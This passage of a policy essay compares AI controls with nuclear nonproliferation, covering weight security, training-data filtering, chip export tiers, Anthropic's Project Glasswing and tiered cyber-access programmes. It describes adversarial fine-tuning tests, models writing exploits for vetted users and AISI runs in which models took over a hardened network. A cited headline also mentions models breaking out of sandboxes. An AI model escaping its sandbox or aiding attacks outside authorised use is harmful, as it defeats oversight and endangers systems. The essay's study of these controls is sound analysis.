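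Theft of weights is also harder to notice than theft of plutonium. An operator can find missing plutonium by weighing the stock, but copying weights leaves the original in place. The size of the file helps a little, because a thief limited to one megabyte per second would need 18 days to copy a file as large as K3's. In 2025 Anthropic began restricting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights.

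Customers can also leak models. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Each customer that receives a copy for its own servers adds another place the developer has to defend.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer that plans to release a model's weights can try to build a model that never learned the dangerous material. The best evidence on this approach comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which Kyle O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. They used automatic filters to remove text about biological threats from some models' training data and left it in for others.

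The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats and about as well as the others on everything else. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation required. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with protections added at the end of training. Anthropic reported similar but smaller results that August. Its filter reduced a model's accuracy on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by 33%, relative to chance, with no clear loss elsewhere.

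The nuclear counterpart to filtering training data is the programme that has converted research reactors since 1978 to run on uranium that isn't enriched enough for a bomb, so that scientists can keep using their reactors but the fuel is of little use to a thief. Enriching that fuel further takes a centrifuge plant, whereas a single document may be enough to supply the knowledge that filtering removed from a model. The *Deep Ignorance* models could still use dangerous information when they were given it, for example through a search tool. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how well filtering works for models a hundred times larger, which might infer the missing information.

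Hacking is harder to filter out of a model than biology, because finding software flaws is so similar to ordinary programming. Moonshot tried with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, by removing cyber-related material from the training data and the reinforcement-learning exercises. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, against 90.5% for an unfiltered version, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It still outscored its predecessor, and nobody had independently checked the results. If a filtered model is still more dangerous than the last one, filtering has at best slowed the spread of hacking skill. It may also make the model less useful to defenders, as the old export keys did with encryption.

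Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI filtered some weapons-related material out of their training data, then had its own staff fine-tune the larger model to be as harmful as possible. Even then, the model did not reach the level of risk at which OpenAI requires stronger precautions. This seems the right test for weights that cannot be recalled, because it estimates what a capable outsider could later do with them. The estimate depends on staff trying as hard as an attacker would and testing for the right dangerous capabilities.

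### The case for open weights

Most people who download weights want to study or use them, and they can do things that hosted access does not allow. They can look inside the model, repeat an experiment on exactly the same version years later, and keep confidential data on their own machines. The researchers who studied filtering needed full control of the models. In July, the British and American testers could run only some of their hacking tests on K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it. Once the weights were public, any laboratory with enough chips could run the rest.

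Open weights also let companies compete to run the same model. Moonshot ran out of computing capacity and had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after launch, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, but other companies could meet the demand because the weights were public. Most early hosts charged the same as Moonshot, so competition did not lower the price at first.

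American companies are split on the subject. Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* reported that about 50 of them, including OpenAI and Google, backed a letter in July asking Washington not to impose sweeping restrictions on downloadable models, while Amazon and Anthropic had not signed. Dean Ball, who by then worked for OpenAI, warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". Such warnings reflect a commercial worry that nobody will pay to develop a model they can get for free. Moonshot's revenue-sharing deal with Amazon suggests that a developer can earn something from its published weights, but it is too early to say whether it can earn enough.

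The June order gave foreign users their strongest argument for open weights. A hospital in Canada that had built its software on Fable 5 lost the model on a Friday evening because of a dispute it had no part in. If it had been running K3 on its own servers, neither Washington nor Beijing could have switched the model off. The hospital would still have needed chips from American designers and depended on Moonshot to publish the next version.

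## Country tiers for AI chips and the cost to civilian users

Anyone who runs an open model such as K3 still needs chips. In January 2025 the United States announced the framework that introduced the control on model weights, which was mainly a plan to ration chips for most of the world. The framework sorted countries into three groups and capped how much AI computing power the middle group could import until the end of 2027. It came closer than any other US policy to a nuclear-style bargain for AI, in which countries accept limits on a dangerous technology and get civilian benefits in return.

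### Three groups of countries

Companies based in the United States or one of its 18 listed partners, such as Japan, Germany and Australia, could buy as many advanced chips as they wanted once they certified that they would not pass them on. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and other countries under a US arms embargo still faced a near-ban. Every other country fell into the middle group, which put India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland alongside Yemen (Harithas 2025, *The AI Diffusion Framework*, Center for Strategic and International Studies).

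The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose partners whose governments prevented diversion and whose companies would use AI in ways that served shared security interests. By that standard, 19 of NATO's 32 members did not qualify, including Poland and the three Baltic states. Harithas suspects that Washington wanted only partners whose export enforcement closely matched its own. The European Commission objected that companies in every EU country should be able to buy American chips without limits.

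Buyers in the middle group had three main ways to get chips. The table converts each limit into Nvidia H100s by dividing it by that chip's total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832.

| Route | Limit | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million TPP | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, total for the country, 2025–2027 | 790 million TPP | 50,000 |
| Trusted operator, per company in each country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion TPP | 100,000 |
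| Trusted operator, per company in each country, 2027 | 5.06 billion TPP | 320,000 |

Small orders needed no licence and did not count against the country's quota, so universities and ordinary companies could keep buying. A government could double its quota by assuring Washington that it would protect the chips.

### One quota as a data centre

A country's ordinary allowance for three years was 50,000 H100s, which would fill about 6,250 servers. With cooling, they would draw around 75 megawatts, roughly what 60,000 American homes use, and Harithas puts the cost of the chips at about $1.25 billion. In 2024, Elon Musk's American company xAI opened a single data centre in Memphis with twice as many H100s.

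BIS meant the quotas to let middle countries develop any model "short of the frontier", but a government that put its whole quota in one building could still have trained a model large enough to fall under the control on weights. Running at a third of full speed, 50,000 H100s would perform 10²⁶ operations in about ten weeks. In practice, many buyers would have shared the chips.

The allowance would also have become less generous each year. BIS set it in TPP, so it would have covered fewer of the newer, faster chips. Harithas converts the 50,000 H100s into about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,000 of its GB300s. The total computing power stays the same, but leading developers were increasing theirs several-fold a year.

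### Trusted operators

BIS reserved the largest allowances for companies it approved as "validated end users". A company based in the United States or a listed partner country could apply once and then build data centres in most of the world. It had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the listed countries and could put no more than 7% in any single country outside them. American companies also had to keep half of theirs at home. Companies from the middle group could apply for a national version of the status. BIS set the limits for that version about a year behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced training to need.

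Applicants had to meet strict security rules and show they were reducing their dependence on Chinese suppliers. The precedent was a deal with G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), a think-tank commentary, describes how G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft in exchange for Nvidia chips. The deal took months, and officials wanted a standard procedure.

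Since one trusted company could eventually hold six times its country's ordinary quota, the quotas mattered most to companies that could not or would not meet the conditions for trusted status. The quotas were partly a way to induce companies to accept American security standards. The Biden White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stated a commercial aim too, saying that the world's AI should run on "American rails".

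### The dispute over cost

The security case for quotas was that it is hard to know who is really buying the chips. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without restrictions. Limiting every buyer in those countries would leave fewer spare chips to divert. The Center for a New American Security endorsed the rule's security aims in *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025) but acknowledged that the rule carried risks.

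Nvidia and Oracle, which both had a lot of money at stake, lobbied hardest against the rule. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, probably more than the 7% limit would allow, and called the rule one of "the most destructive to ever hit the U.S. technology industry". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, praised the rule's approach in the *Wall Street Journal*. He also had an interest, because Anthropic sells no chips and would benefit if foreign competitors had fewer. Microsoft stood to gain an advantage over local cloud companies as a trusted operator, but it still asked the Trump administration to drop the quotas.

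Harithas's data-centre figures give a rough ceiling on lost sales. More than 75% of the world's AI data-centre capacity was in the United States and the listed countries. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the year to January 2025 was about $115 billion. If sales followed capacity, at most $29 billion a year went to all other countries, including China. The real loss would have been much smaller, because American cloud companies could still build in the middle countries and buyers elsewhere were waiting for chips. Oracle's description therefore looks exaggerated, at least for the first few years.

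The cost would have been severe for a few host countries. Harithas reports projections that Malaysia's data-centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 by 2027. A data centre holding the full quota would have used about 2% of that 2027 capacity. Trusted operators could have filled more, but local owners, many of whom had borrowed heavily to build, would have depended on them for tenants. Reliance Industries wanted a 3,000-megawatt site in India, and a Brazilian company had proposed one of 4,750 megawatts.

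But some of this business worried US officials. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, expected to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027, nearly a fifth of the projected total.

Opponents also predicted that buyers would turn to Huawei. Carnegie and Harithas doubted this because Huawei could not make enough chips even for Chinese customers. Harithas cites a projection of 1.8 million Huawei AI chips by the end of 2025, against 14.3 million accelerators in American data centres, and later reports of Huawei's output suggest that the Huawei figure was too high. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system using 3,000 Huawei chips, but her office withdrew the statement the next day.

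The sceptics were right about chips, but Chinese models spread abroad much more easily. The National Law Review reports that by mid-2026 they accounted for about 61% of the text processed by OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. OpenRouter attracts price-conscious developers, so the share across all AI use is certainly lower. Still, much of the argument in 2025 overlooked the fact that customers can stop using American AI companies and continue to rely on Nvidia chips.

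Harithas worried more about a slow drift away from the United States than about a sudden switch to China. Middle-tier countries might work together to build AI systems that were good enough and did not depend on either power. He argued that telling countries they were unlikely to win is very different from forbidding them to try. The rule may have encouraged open-weight releases, because a model trained abroad on American chips escaped US control once its developer published the weights.

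How much this matters depends on the kind of race the United States is in. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* argues that the contest with China will be a marathon to put AI to use, and that security officials are wrong to prepare for a sprint to artificial general intelligence. In a marathon, losing foreign customers hurts the United States and a one-year delay helps little. But if advanced AI is decisive and two or three years away, as some of the rule's supporters believed, the same delay could justify a good deal of resentment.

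### Atoms for Peace and the cost of forgoing enrichment

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its parties help with peaceful nuclear energy, a practice older than the treaty. President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace" at the United Nations in December 1953, and the next year Congress changed the law so that the United States could share nuclear technology under bilateral agreements. American companies built research reactors in dozens of countries, including Iran and Pakistan, and American laboratories trained foreign scientists. The recipients promised to use the technology peacefully and accepted inspections.

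Scholars disagree about whether civilian nuclear assistance spread nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving it were more likely to start weapons programmes. In 2017 Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to acquire weapons, partly because such programmes attract scrutiny and make sanctions more damaging. Either way, sharing gave suppliers influence they would not have had if they had refused everyone.

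Suppliers could also offer nearly all the civilian value of nuclear power while keeping enrichment, the most dangerous step, to themselves. A large power reactor needs a little over 100,000 separative work units of enrichment a year. At about $200 each, that costs over $20 million, while the reactor produces several hundred million dollars' worth of electricity. An enrichment plant of that size would cost far more to build and could instead produce enough material for about 20 bombs a year. Most countries therefore had little economic reason to enrich uranium themselves. Reactors also mainly serve one sector, electricity.

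The UAE gave up enrichment and still has a full nuclear power industry. In its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, it promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. South Korean companies then built four reactors at Barakah, which now supply about a quarter of the country's electricity.

Countries that bought reactor fuel had to trust their suppliers to keep delivering it. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States promised fuel for the Tarapur power station near Mumbai for its working life. After India's 1974 nuclear test, Congress passed a law in 1978 that required buyers to put all their nuclear sites under safeguards. India refused, American supplies stopped, and France took over in the early 1980s. Partly to reassure other buyers, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened a fuel bank in Kazakhstan in 2017 with enough low-enriched uranium to start one large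 reactor. A country that loses its supply for political reasons can buy fuel from the bank.

### Hosted access as fuel without enrichment

The January 2025 framework did not restrict hosted access to AI models, so a company in a middle-tier country could get much of AI's civilian value without the weights or a large stock of chips. This resembles the nuclear offer of fuel without enrichment, and the comparison is reasonable for people drafting letters or writing ordinary software.

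The comparison between hosted AI access and reactor fuel is much weaker for governments and many businesses. A reactor runs for 18 months or more on a load of fuel, and its owner can store several loads in advance. Hosted access can end within hours, as it did for users of Fable 5. Buying it is more like importing electricity from a country that can disconnect the line. A customer may also have to send confidential records to the supplier, whereas a fuel buyer reveals very little.

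Supplying hosted access to a model is also less safe than supplying reactor fuel. The fuel cannot explode like a bomb, but the model may have dangerous capabilities that the developer's safeguards are meant to block. Hosting prevents customers from copying the weights, but it does not remove those capabilities.

Owning chips protects a country against a cut-off better than hosted access does. A data centre that has its chips can run an open-weight model until the hardware wears out or becomes uneconomic. A quota restricts the chips a country would want if it feared losing hosted access. The framework thus pushed middle countries to depend more on American companies without guaranteeing them against a change of policy in Washington.

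### Gulf deals and the export programme

The Trump administration announced in May 2025, during the president's visit to the Gulf, that it would drop the framework. Nvidia agreed to sell 18,000 GB300s to Humain, a new Saudi state-owned AI company, as the first part of a much larger order. In Abu Dhabi, Trump and the UAE's president announced a data-centre campus that G42 would build and that would eventually draw 5,000 megawatts. American companies would use most of its capacity, and the UAE promised to invest in American data centres. Reuters reported a preliminary plan to let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year.

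The early licences were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, subject to security and reporting conditions. Using Harithas's conversion, that is about 130,000 H100s per company, which is more than the framework's ordinary quota for a whole country but only slightly more than the 120,000 that a trusted national operator could have held in early 2026. The new policy therefore gave G42 roughly what the old one had offered. But leaders negotiated the terms privately, and a company in a country with less to invest had no published procedure for applying.

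In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create an export programme for the "American AI technology stack". Groups of companies could propose packages that combine chips, cloud services, models, security and applications for uses such as health care or farming. The government would help selected packages with loans, guarantees and diplomatic support.

Like Atoms for Peace, the American AI export programme uses public money to promote technology abroad, but it requires little in return. Eisenhower's programme led to agreements in which recipient governments made lasting promises about use and inspection. The AI programme is mainly a way to win customers before Chinese companies do, and any security conditions are set in export licences. It also creates no right to civilian technology, comparable to Article IV of the NPT, that a buyer could invoke if American policy changed.

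The old rule remained in the regulations, but the Commerce Department did not enforce it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that the department's announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule that it should have submitted to Congress, according to The National Law Review. In July the department still listed a replacement among its plans.

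### Foreign reactions to the June 2026 shutdown

The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that the risk of depending on American models was real. At a G7 summit lunch that month with Trump and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off ...", this would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies building on their products. His argument appealed to American self-interest, since the export programme depends on foreigners being willing to build on American models.

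The Indian business newspaper Mint described American control as moving "up the stack" from chips to models, and found it paradoxical to exclude foreign researchers from a field that global talent had helped the United States to lead. A column in Business Standard, another Indian newspaper, called the order impossible to carry out because many of the people working on Anthropic's models were not American. It added that the policy assumed AI companies would comply, the technology would not leak and nobody would replicate it.

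The same columnist wrote that most trade restrictions justified by security in recent years had really been protectionist, but thought it too soon to say the same of AI restrictions. China was then considering limits on its own models, even though cheap models had extended its influence, and the columnist took this as a sign that governments' fears might be genuine.

Many governments have responded by promoting "sovereign AI", meaning models and computing power under national control, but they have few independent sources to draw on. The National Law Review reports that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier development. The UAE's K2 Think model and Singapore's SEA-LION both build on Alibaba's Qwen. South Korea reportedly dropped the internet company Naver from its national programme because its model relied on components from elsewhere.

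Building on an open Chinese model protects a country from a sudden cut-off but does not guarantee it the next version, and nearly all of these projects run on Nvidia chips. Sovereign AI can give a country valuable time to adjust after losing a supplier, but almost no country can become fully independent at present.

### When denial lasts

BIS gave up on the country quotas two days before exporters had to comply with them. The narrower restriction on Chinese companies has fared better. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that a company based in an embargoed country, or with a parent there, still needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it wants them. The November 2026 rule on rented chips extends that approach to data centres serving Chinese customers. Neither rule limits an Indian bank buying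 chips for itself, which leaves far fewer governments and companies with a reason to oppose them.

Narrow denial is harder to enforce, however, because exporters and officials must find out whether companies in third countries have Chinese parents, as the long investigation of Megaspeed showed. Under a quota, officials did not have to check who owned every buyer. Officials may also relax narrow denial for a rich customer. By May 2026, BIS had approved about 879,000 chips for Chinese companies, more than 17 times the ordinary three-year quota that the framework would have given India.

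Denying a technology to most of the world seems sustainable only if those denied it can get nearly all of its civilian value in another form, on terms they trust. Reactor fuel met that condition for most countries. Hosted access to AI models meets it for many individual users, but hardly for a hospital or ministry that would be in trouble if the service stopped overnight. Suppliers could offer guarantees, such as long notice before any cut-off. A closer equivalent to the IAEA's fuel bank would require a copy of the model weights in a third country, beyond the supplier's control, which would give thieves another copy to target.

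## The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Two months before the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic restricted an earlier Mythos model on its own initiative. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to offer the model to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain widely used software. Anthropic expected rivals to match the model before long and wanted defenders to find and fix flaws in their software first.

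### Who got the model and what they found

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), states that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic had not yet developed safeguards good enough to block the model's most dangerous answers.

Eleven partners joined Anthropic at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and all are headquartered in the United States. Partners could use the model to search their own code and open-source software for vulnerabilities, and to test their systems by attacking them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

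One of the first flaws Mythos Preview found was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Mythos Preview also combined several flaws in Linux to get from an ordinary user's account to complete control of a machine. Maintainers had fixed all of these flaws before Anthropic described them.

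By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

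Anthropic then loosened the restriction in stages. On 9 June, nine weeks after the launch of Mythos Preview, it released Fable 5, a protected version of a Mythos model, to the public. In August it let business customers scan their code with Mythos 5 through a tool that returns findings and suggested patches but does not let them prompt the model (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). From 6 October, six months after the Preview launch, individual security researchers could apply to use Mythos models directly.

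### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI gave more people access sooner. On 14 April, in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it said it was extending a programme for cyber defenders to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, after checking their identities. Users in the highest tier got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's main model that refuses fewer security requests. The company wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

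*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, May 2026) illustrated the tiers with a request to write an attack on a published flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused. For a verified defender, the same model wrote the attack and a test server to run it on, but would not try it on a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program for attacking live targets and tried it on the test server.

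Anthropic had a similar system by October, with terms set out in its *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Company and level | Who can get it | What the model will help with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Anyone | General work, with standard protections |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Finding flaws, analysing malware, checking patches |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5-Cyber | A small group of vetted defenders | Authorised attacks on live systems |
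| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks and writing attack tools |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |

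These tiers work much like end-use controls that a company runs itself, because whether a request is allowed depends on who makes it and for what purpose. Anthropic requires most members to let it keep their data so it can monitor for misuse, and it can withdraw access at its discretion.

### The idea of an adaptation buffer

In 2025, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, set out a rationale for this kind of release in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She distinguished policies to monitor the leading developers from policies to contain a particular skill. The best model costs more to train each year, so a government can keep track of the few companies that can afford it. But a fixed skill, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, gets cheaper to develop every year, so a policy of denying it has to cover more and more people.

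She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more invasive and less effective.

Toner still sees value in delay. She calls the period between a skill's first appearance and its general spread an "adaptation buffer", during which society can prepare for what criminals will soon be able to do. Developers can lengthen the buffer by temporarily holding back a model, and better forecasts can start it earlier. She also found that many people who call for nonproliferation say, when pressed, that they want only a year or two of delay, so some of the disagreement may be about words.

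*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed measures that reduce the harm from a given level of spread. It sorts them into ways to avoid harmful use, defend against it and remedy its effects. For example, police can deter a ransomware gang, a patch can keep the gang out of a hospital's network, and backups can get the wards running again if it gets in.

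In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. They object to restrictions that act on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burden companies rather than attackers, and bypass the normal lawmaking process. They expect governments that rely on denial to keep demanding stronger powers, because open models are only months behind the leading ones. One breakthrough that made training cheaper could then defeat the controls, and would do more damage in an unprepared society.

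Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence is the history of automated tools for finding flaws. Fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks, have outperformed people for years and are free to download. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because they know their own systems better. I think this precedent is reassuring about finding flaws but less so about exploiting them. A fuzzer reports a crash, and someone with skill still has to turn it into an attack, whereas Mythos Preview both found flaws and turned them into attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions were painful and that this one won't be smooth by default.

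### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Glasswing tested the buffer idea in practice. Companies that fixed their own code did well. Besides Mozilla's fixes, businesses using Anthropic's scanning tool with a weaker public model patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers began working through the serious ones, reproducing each flaw, checking whether a fix already existed and writing a report for the maintainer. Anthropic also sent 1,129 unreviewed findings to maintainers who had asked for them. Some maintainers, already overloaded with poor AI-written bug reports, asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and by 22 May maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 that Anthropic had reported. The Cloud Security Alliance,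 an industry body, counted 97 fixes for 1,596 reports of flaws of all severities.

Anthropic replied that it was early in the 90 days that researchers usually give maintainers before publishing a flaw, and that some fixes go unannounced. That was a fair answer in May. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck looked again around the start of September. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he reported 26,153 findings in total, about a tenth of which had reached Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421.

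Even if the higher figure is right, and all 421 fixes came from the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported by May, along with the 247 ledger entries marked as withdrawn or duplicates, more than half of those flaws would have passed the 90-day mark without a recorded fix. Fixes rose from 97 to 421 in a little over three months, or about 100 a month. At that rate, the reports already sent would take another year and a half to clear.

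The backlog is probably less dangerous than it looks. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity's employer sells advice on which flaws matter most, so it benefits from doubts about Anthropic's ratings, but his figures come from Anthropic's own ledger.

A patch also protects only those who install it. Microsoft fixed the flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017, but the attack still disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England two months later because many organisations had not updated their machines. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what a patch changed, so each fix makes users who don't install it a little less safe.

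### When comparable models arrived

In June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI was faster, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, five months after Mythos Preview appeared. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reports tests of that model and its successor on a simulated company network. The network had much stronger defences than the one Mythos Preview had broken into in April, and no deliberately planted way in. Both models took it over in every run they completed. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

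AISI had switched off the models' protections, and the network had automated defences but no staff to respond to an attack. A mistake in a router also gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments because of the result, but the result does not show that AI can break into any well-run company.

OpenAI released its model with protections and restricted access to its full hacking skills, so the release did not end the buffer, as an open-weight model of similar skill would. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, found that the best open model on Epoch's hacking index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores of closed models from half a year earlier. If that gap held, an open model as capable as Mythos Preview would arrive in October or November 2026.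 But protections against distillation reportedly helped delay Z.ai's next large model. If so, limited denial lengthened the buffer in the way Toner hoped.

The new models also kept finding more flaws. Mozilla had hardened Firefox with several generations of Claude, and one of its engineers said each round left fewer and subtler bugs. But Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, roughly doubled the discovery results of Mythos 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). So a thorough check by one model does not make a program safe from the next. Still, as long as Mozilla keeps scanning with newer models, an attacker with an older one will mostly find flaws that Mozilla has already fixed. Toner thinks this defence can work to some extent, but does not want to depend on it.

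### Patches and vaccines

A software company can write a patch once, copy it for free and send it to millions of browsers overnight. Some defences take far longer to deploy, because hospital scanners and factory controllers may run for decades on software that nobody updates.

Defending against biological threats is slower than defending against hacking at nearly every step. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation, and manufacturers then had to make billions of doses. The previous record, for the mumps vaccine, was about four years. If open models trail closed ones in biology by six or seven months, as they do in hacking, even a repeat of the Covid effort would finish after open models had caught up.

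Other defences fit better into a short buffer. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. She also lists broad-spectrum antivirals and a universal flu vaccine, but work on those would have to be under way years before anyone needed them. For a few known diseases, that work is already done. The United States, for example, stockpiles enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that could help a novice make a known pathogen.

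Kapoor and Narayanan are more optimistic, because a biological attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can act at each of those points. If would-be attackers today mainly lack laboratory skill, a more knowledgeable model changes little, but if they mainly lack knowledge, the slow pace of vaccines is a strong reason to keep biological skills out of open models for as long as possible, even if that hinders some research.

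Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a verification programme for biomedical researchers alongside the one for cyber defenders. But a vetted biologist can't produce the equivalent of a patch in two weeks, so early access does less to protect everyone else in biology than in cybersecurity.

### Who gets protected first

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Several of the first partners sell security products, and early access could give them an advantage over competitors. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, the nonproliferation specialists Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue more generally that AI companies can now change global security faster than governments can write rules. In the nuclear system, governments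 decide who may receive sensitive goods, and voters or other governments can at least hold them to account.

The companies have answered part of this objection. Choosing partners by how many people depend on their code is defensible, and a fix to Linux protects millions of users who never had access to the model. Both companies now publish criteria for applicants, and Anthropic aims to decide on its lowest tier within two days. Anthropic has also suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the work. But it still makes the final decision, and foreign institutions waited far longer than the first American partners.

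Outsiders also had to take much of this on trust. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move", complained that Anthropic withheld the details, and denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, and it published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports so it can later prove what it knew. Mozilla's results and AISI's tests are evidence that the model was an advance, though AISI measured attacks on networks, a different skill from finding flaws in code. If Schneier is right, attackers already had comparable tools and the buffer was shorter than Anthropic claimed.

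The organisations least able to defend themselves gained least from the limited release. CyberScoop reported that three industry groups had warned that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI. Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing "important but insufficient" and want similar help for schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies. They blame governments for much of the shortfall. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, while a president can restrict an AI company without them.

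In August, Anthropic set up a $35 million fund for open-source software, paid in credits for its models. These can buy more scanning and draft patches, and some of the grants are for automating repairs. But the credits don't pay volunteer maintainers for the time it takes to decide whether a patch is safe to ship.

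## Proposals for international inspection of AI development

Anthropic judged for itself how dangerous Mythos Preview was and who could safely use it. A rival government would want to check such a judgement, and would want even more to know what another state was building in secret. Governments rely on the IAEA for this kind of checking of civilian nuclear material. Several researchers have worked out what a similar inspectorate for AI might do, borrowing heavily from the IAEA, whose basic method is keeping accounts of nuclear material.

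### How nuclear accounting works

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how nuclear inspections work. A state declares every facility that holds nuclear material, apart from mines, mills and some waste sites. Operators keep accounts of what enters and leaves each area. Inspectors check these accounts against the material itself by counting and weighing containers, measuring them with radiation detectors, and sending samples to a laboratory.

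At the end of each accounting period they work out a balance:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel starts the year with 120 kg. It receives 800 kg and ships out 790 kg, so 130 kg should remain. The inspectors measure 124 kg, which leaves 6 kg missing.

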